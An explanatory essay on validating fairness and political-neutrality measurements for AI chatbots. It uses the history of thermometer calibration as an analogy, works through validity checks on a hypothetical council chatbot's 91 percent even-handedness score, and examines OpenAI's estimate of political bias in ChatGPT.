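People who want to measure fairness sometimes take comfort from the history of temperature. Early instrument makers couldn't check a thermometer against the correct temperature because nobody knew it. People need some idea of what temperature is to decide what counts as measuring it, but they learn what it is largely by measuring it. Philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen call this the problem of coordination.

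As Cronbach and Meehl describe it, people first judged temperature by touch. A column of mercury usually rose when things felt hotter, and different observers agreed on its height. It also gave nearly the same reading whenever a particular substance melted, which touch could not do. People came to trust the thermometer over their hands, and physicists later explained why it worked.

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang has shown how hard it was to check thermometers between the freezing and boiling points of water. Makers marked 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, then divided the space between into equal steps. But liquids expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. No one could find out which liquid expanded evenly without already knowing the true temperatures.

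In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with one another even if they differed in construction. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well. Regnault could therefore prefer air thermometers without knowing any true temperatures.

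### Where fairness differs from temperature

Testers of neutrality can begin in a similar way. Both sides of the camera dispute would call an answer slanted if it insulted the opponents and praised the council, so such answers can serve as fixed points. Any test that rates them neutral is faulty. Two tests might agree on these clear cases and still disagree on milder ones, as mercury and alcohol thermometers did at 50 degrees. The philosopher Eran Tal points out that when two procedures disagree, we can't tell from the readings alone whether one is inaccurate or they measure different quantities. The conflicting results for Grok in 2026 could likewise have either explanation.

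The comparison fails beyond that point. People usually agree on which of two cups of water is hotter, but supporters and opponents of a policy often disagree on which of two answers is more slanted. Regnault's method of requiring consistent readings from an instrument doesn't help much in choosing between error rates and predictive value, because a tester can calculate both exactly and repeatedly. Physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why some thermometers were better, but no comparable theory shows which definition of fairness is correct.

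The choice of a fairness measure also affects people's interests more directly than Regnault's choice of air over mercury for thermometers did, because a court's choice of measure can change who goes to jail. And a developer can train a model to do well on a known test, whereas the choice of thermometer doesn't change the temperature at which water boils.

### Four levels between an idea and a score

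When a score looks wrong, the tester needs to know whether to change the definition or the procedure. Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels for this purpose.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a word | All the things residents want from a "neutral" chatbot |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition linked to things people can observe | Supporters and opponents get equally many relevant arguments, equally well supported |
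| Measurement instrument | The procedure | Pairs of requests, grading rules, graders and a method of averaging |
| Measurement | The result | 91 percent |

They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition then exists only in the grading rules and code, which few outsiders can read. If the council publishes the definition separately, residents can criticize it, and a programmer can check the code against it.

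The levels also help when two tests conflict. If both apply the same definition to the same answers, at least one instrument is inaccurate. If their definitions differ, both instruments may be working properly.

### When two fairness measures disagree

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the well-known disputes over fairness measures are disputes over what fairness means. In the COMPAS case, ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly from the same records but disagreed about whether error rates or predictive value should be equal, a choice about values that better arithmetic could not have settled.

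This seems right for COMPAS, but it doesn't cover every dispute. Hellman, for instance, treats unequal error rates only as a reason to suspect unfairness. A critic could share Hellman's idea of fairness and still doubt that unequal error rates are a good warning sign, and evidence could help settle that disagreement.

Sometimes the meaning is clear but the measure is poor. Some American hospitals wanted to give extra care to patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software they used to choose them predicted future costs instead. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such program were Black. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.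 We can see from this that cost was the wrong measure of need without settling what fairness means.

### What the reviewers of 445 benchmarks found

Many published benchmarks lack the information needed for such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks covered all kinds of abilities and behavior, not only bias.

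| Feature of the articles | Share |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Present evidence that it does so | 53.4% |
| Use error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8 percent were contested, so only about 41 percent of all articles had a definition most specialists would accept. Omitting statistics is harder to excuse than using a contested definition. If one model scores 91 percent and another 89 percent on 200 questions, chance could easily account for the difference.

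When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles for the review, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance. The review's sample also excludes tests that companies release without formal peer review, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for test designers. It recommends studying a model's errors individually. If the council's chatbot gave an opponent a poor answer because it confused two streets with similar names, the failure is real but may have nothing to do with slant. The checklist also recommends keeping some questions secret, so that the tester can later check whether a model has learned the published ones.

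### Taking an even-handedness score through the checks

Suppose the council tests its chatbot with 200 pairs of requests, ten pairs on each of 20 local issues. In each pair, one request comes from a supporter of a proposal and the other from an opponent. The graders decide that both sides got equally good help in 182 pairs, so the council reports an even-handedness score of 91 percent.

Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of validity and add test–retest reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives similar results. They treat validity as a matter of degree, so a score can do well on some checks and badly on others.

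| Check | Good evidence | Sign of failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability: repeated results are similar | The same pairs pass a week later | Different pairs fail each time | Collect several answers to each request |
| Face validity: results look plausible | Residents who read the passing pairs see equal help | Pairs pass although both replies are empty | Require relevant arguments |
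| Content validity: the test covers the whole concept and nothing else | Both sides find the grading rules complete | The rules ignore tone, and replies lecture opponents | Grade tone, or give the score a narrower name |
| Convergent validity: results match good measures of the same thing | Experts who compare the arguments reach similar verdicts | Experts find unequal help in many passing pairs | Check whether the definitions or the graders differ |
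| Discriminant validity: results don't match measures of unrelated things too closely | Padding a reply with filler leaves the verdict alone | The longer reply wins whatever it contains | Tell graders to ignore length, then retest them |
| Predictive validity: results predict related things outside the test | Chatbots with higher scores treat real requests more equally | High scorers treat real requests no better | Use requests that residents have sent |
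| Hypothesis validity: results fit what people already know | A chatbot with orders to favor the council scores lower | It scores just as high | Rewrite the grading rules |
| Consequential validity: using the score has acceptable effects | Developers improve the weaker answers | Developers cut the better answers to match | Report the quality of help as well |

A test can give the same total twice even though different items fail each time. Suppose the council repeats the test and again finds 18 failing pairs out of 200, but only 2 of them also failed the first time. Chance alone would produce about that much overlap (18 × 18 ÷ 200 = 1.6). The council then has a fair estimate of how often the chatbot fails, but it can't tell which issues cause the failures.

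If the same 18 pairs fail every time, the council can learn from their topics. Suppose they include all ten pairs about speed cameras. The chatbot then scores 0 percent on cameras and 96 percent on everything else. The 91 percent average is correct, but a resident who wants to know about the cameras needs the separate figure.

For the convergent check, the council should compare its score with at least one validated test. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between unvalidated measures can create false confidence. For example, two risk programs that use arrests to represent crime would probably agree with each other, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

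The last check in the table concerns what happens after the council publishes the score. Suppose the chatbot gives supporters five good arguments and opponents three. A developer could make the pair pass by adding two good arguments for opponents or by deleting two of the supporters'. Both changes would raise the score equally, but deleting arguments would leave residents worse informed.

Any of these changes creates a new test, so the council should repeat the checks. It shouldn't assume that a difference from the old 91 percent means the chatbot has changed.

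### What a report should state

Wallach and colleagues want every measurement reported with its definition, instrument and validity checks, and they expect stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Readers of a claim of bias or neutrality need at least the details below.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | Both sides get equally many relevant arguments, equally well supported |
| Use | Answering residents' questions about council proposals |
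| Judges | Three supporters and three opponents of each proposal, who didn't know which chatbot wrote the replies; their level of agreement |
| Prompts | 200 pairs on 20 issues, adapted from residents' emails; 150 published and 50 kept secret |
| Model settings | Exact version, hidden instructions, web search on, memory off, default randomness, one answer per request |
| Date | November 2–6, 2026 |
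| Uncertainty | 91 percent, plus or minus 7 percentage points |
| Result under a rival definition | 63 percent of supporters and 48 percent of opponents approve of the same replies |

The test date matters because a company may update a chatbot without renaming it, and the settings matter because web search or memory can change the chatbot's answers.

The margin of error depends on how the prompts relate to one another. For 200 unrelated pairs, the usual formula gives:

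1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 200) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

But a chatbot that fails one pair about cameras is likely to fail other pairs about them, so ten pairs on one issue provide less information than ten pairs on ten issues. If the correlation between results on the same issue is 0.2, the margin has to grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7, to nearly 7 points. Adding issues would reduce the margin more than adding pairs on the same issues.

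If the council also reports the result under a rival definition, readers who reject its standard can still use the test. In the example, the chatbot gives both sides similar help, but opponents like its replies less. The council should choose the rival definition before it sees the results, and preferably ask a critic to suggest one. Otherwise it could try several and publish only the one whose result agrees with its own score.

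### OpenAI's estimate for everyday use

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any signs of political bias. It applied the grading method from its political bias test to a sample of real traffic. Real traffic is better evidence of ordinary use than invented prompts, and the figure is a reasonable estimate of how often ChatGPT responses of any kind are politically biased.

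But most people would probably like to know how often ChatGPT is biased when it discusses politics. The estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If every biased response is a political one, then:

biased share of political responses = biased share of all responses ÷ political share of all responses

OpenAI's post doesn't give the political share, so the table uses three assumed values.

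| Assumed political share of all responses | Highest biased share of political responses |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

If 1 percent of responses were political, 10,000 responses would include 100 political ones and at most 1 biased one. OpenAI's ceiling would then be 1 percent of political responses, which is still low but 100 times the published figure. The true rate could be well below the ceiling in every row. OpenAI attributes the low estimate partly to politically slanted questions being rare and partly to the model's resistance to bias, but a reader can't tell how much each contributes.

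The post also omits the sample size, the margin of error and the score at which a response counted as biased. The cutoff matters because even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero. The sample size matters too, because a tester who found no biased responses would need to have checked about 30,000 to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 percent.

Errors by the AI grader could also affect the estimate. The grader flagged so few responses that it can't have wrongly flagged many. But it could have missed biased ones, and if it missed half of them, the ceiling would double to 0.02 percent. OpenAI could check for missed bias by having people with different politics read a random sample of the political responses that the grader passed.

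OpenAI could answer the question about politics more directly by sampling only political responses. If it checked 300 and found none biased, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of political responses were biased, without estimating how much of ChatGPT's traffic is political.
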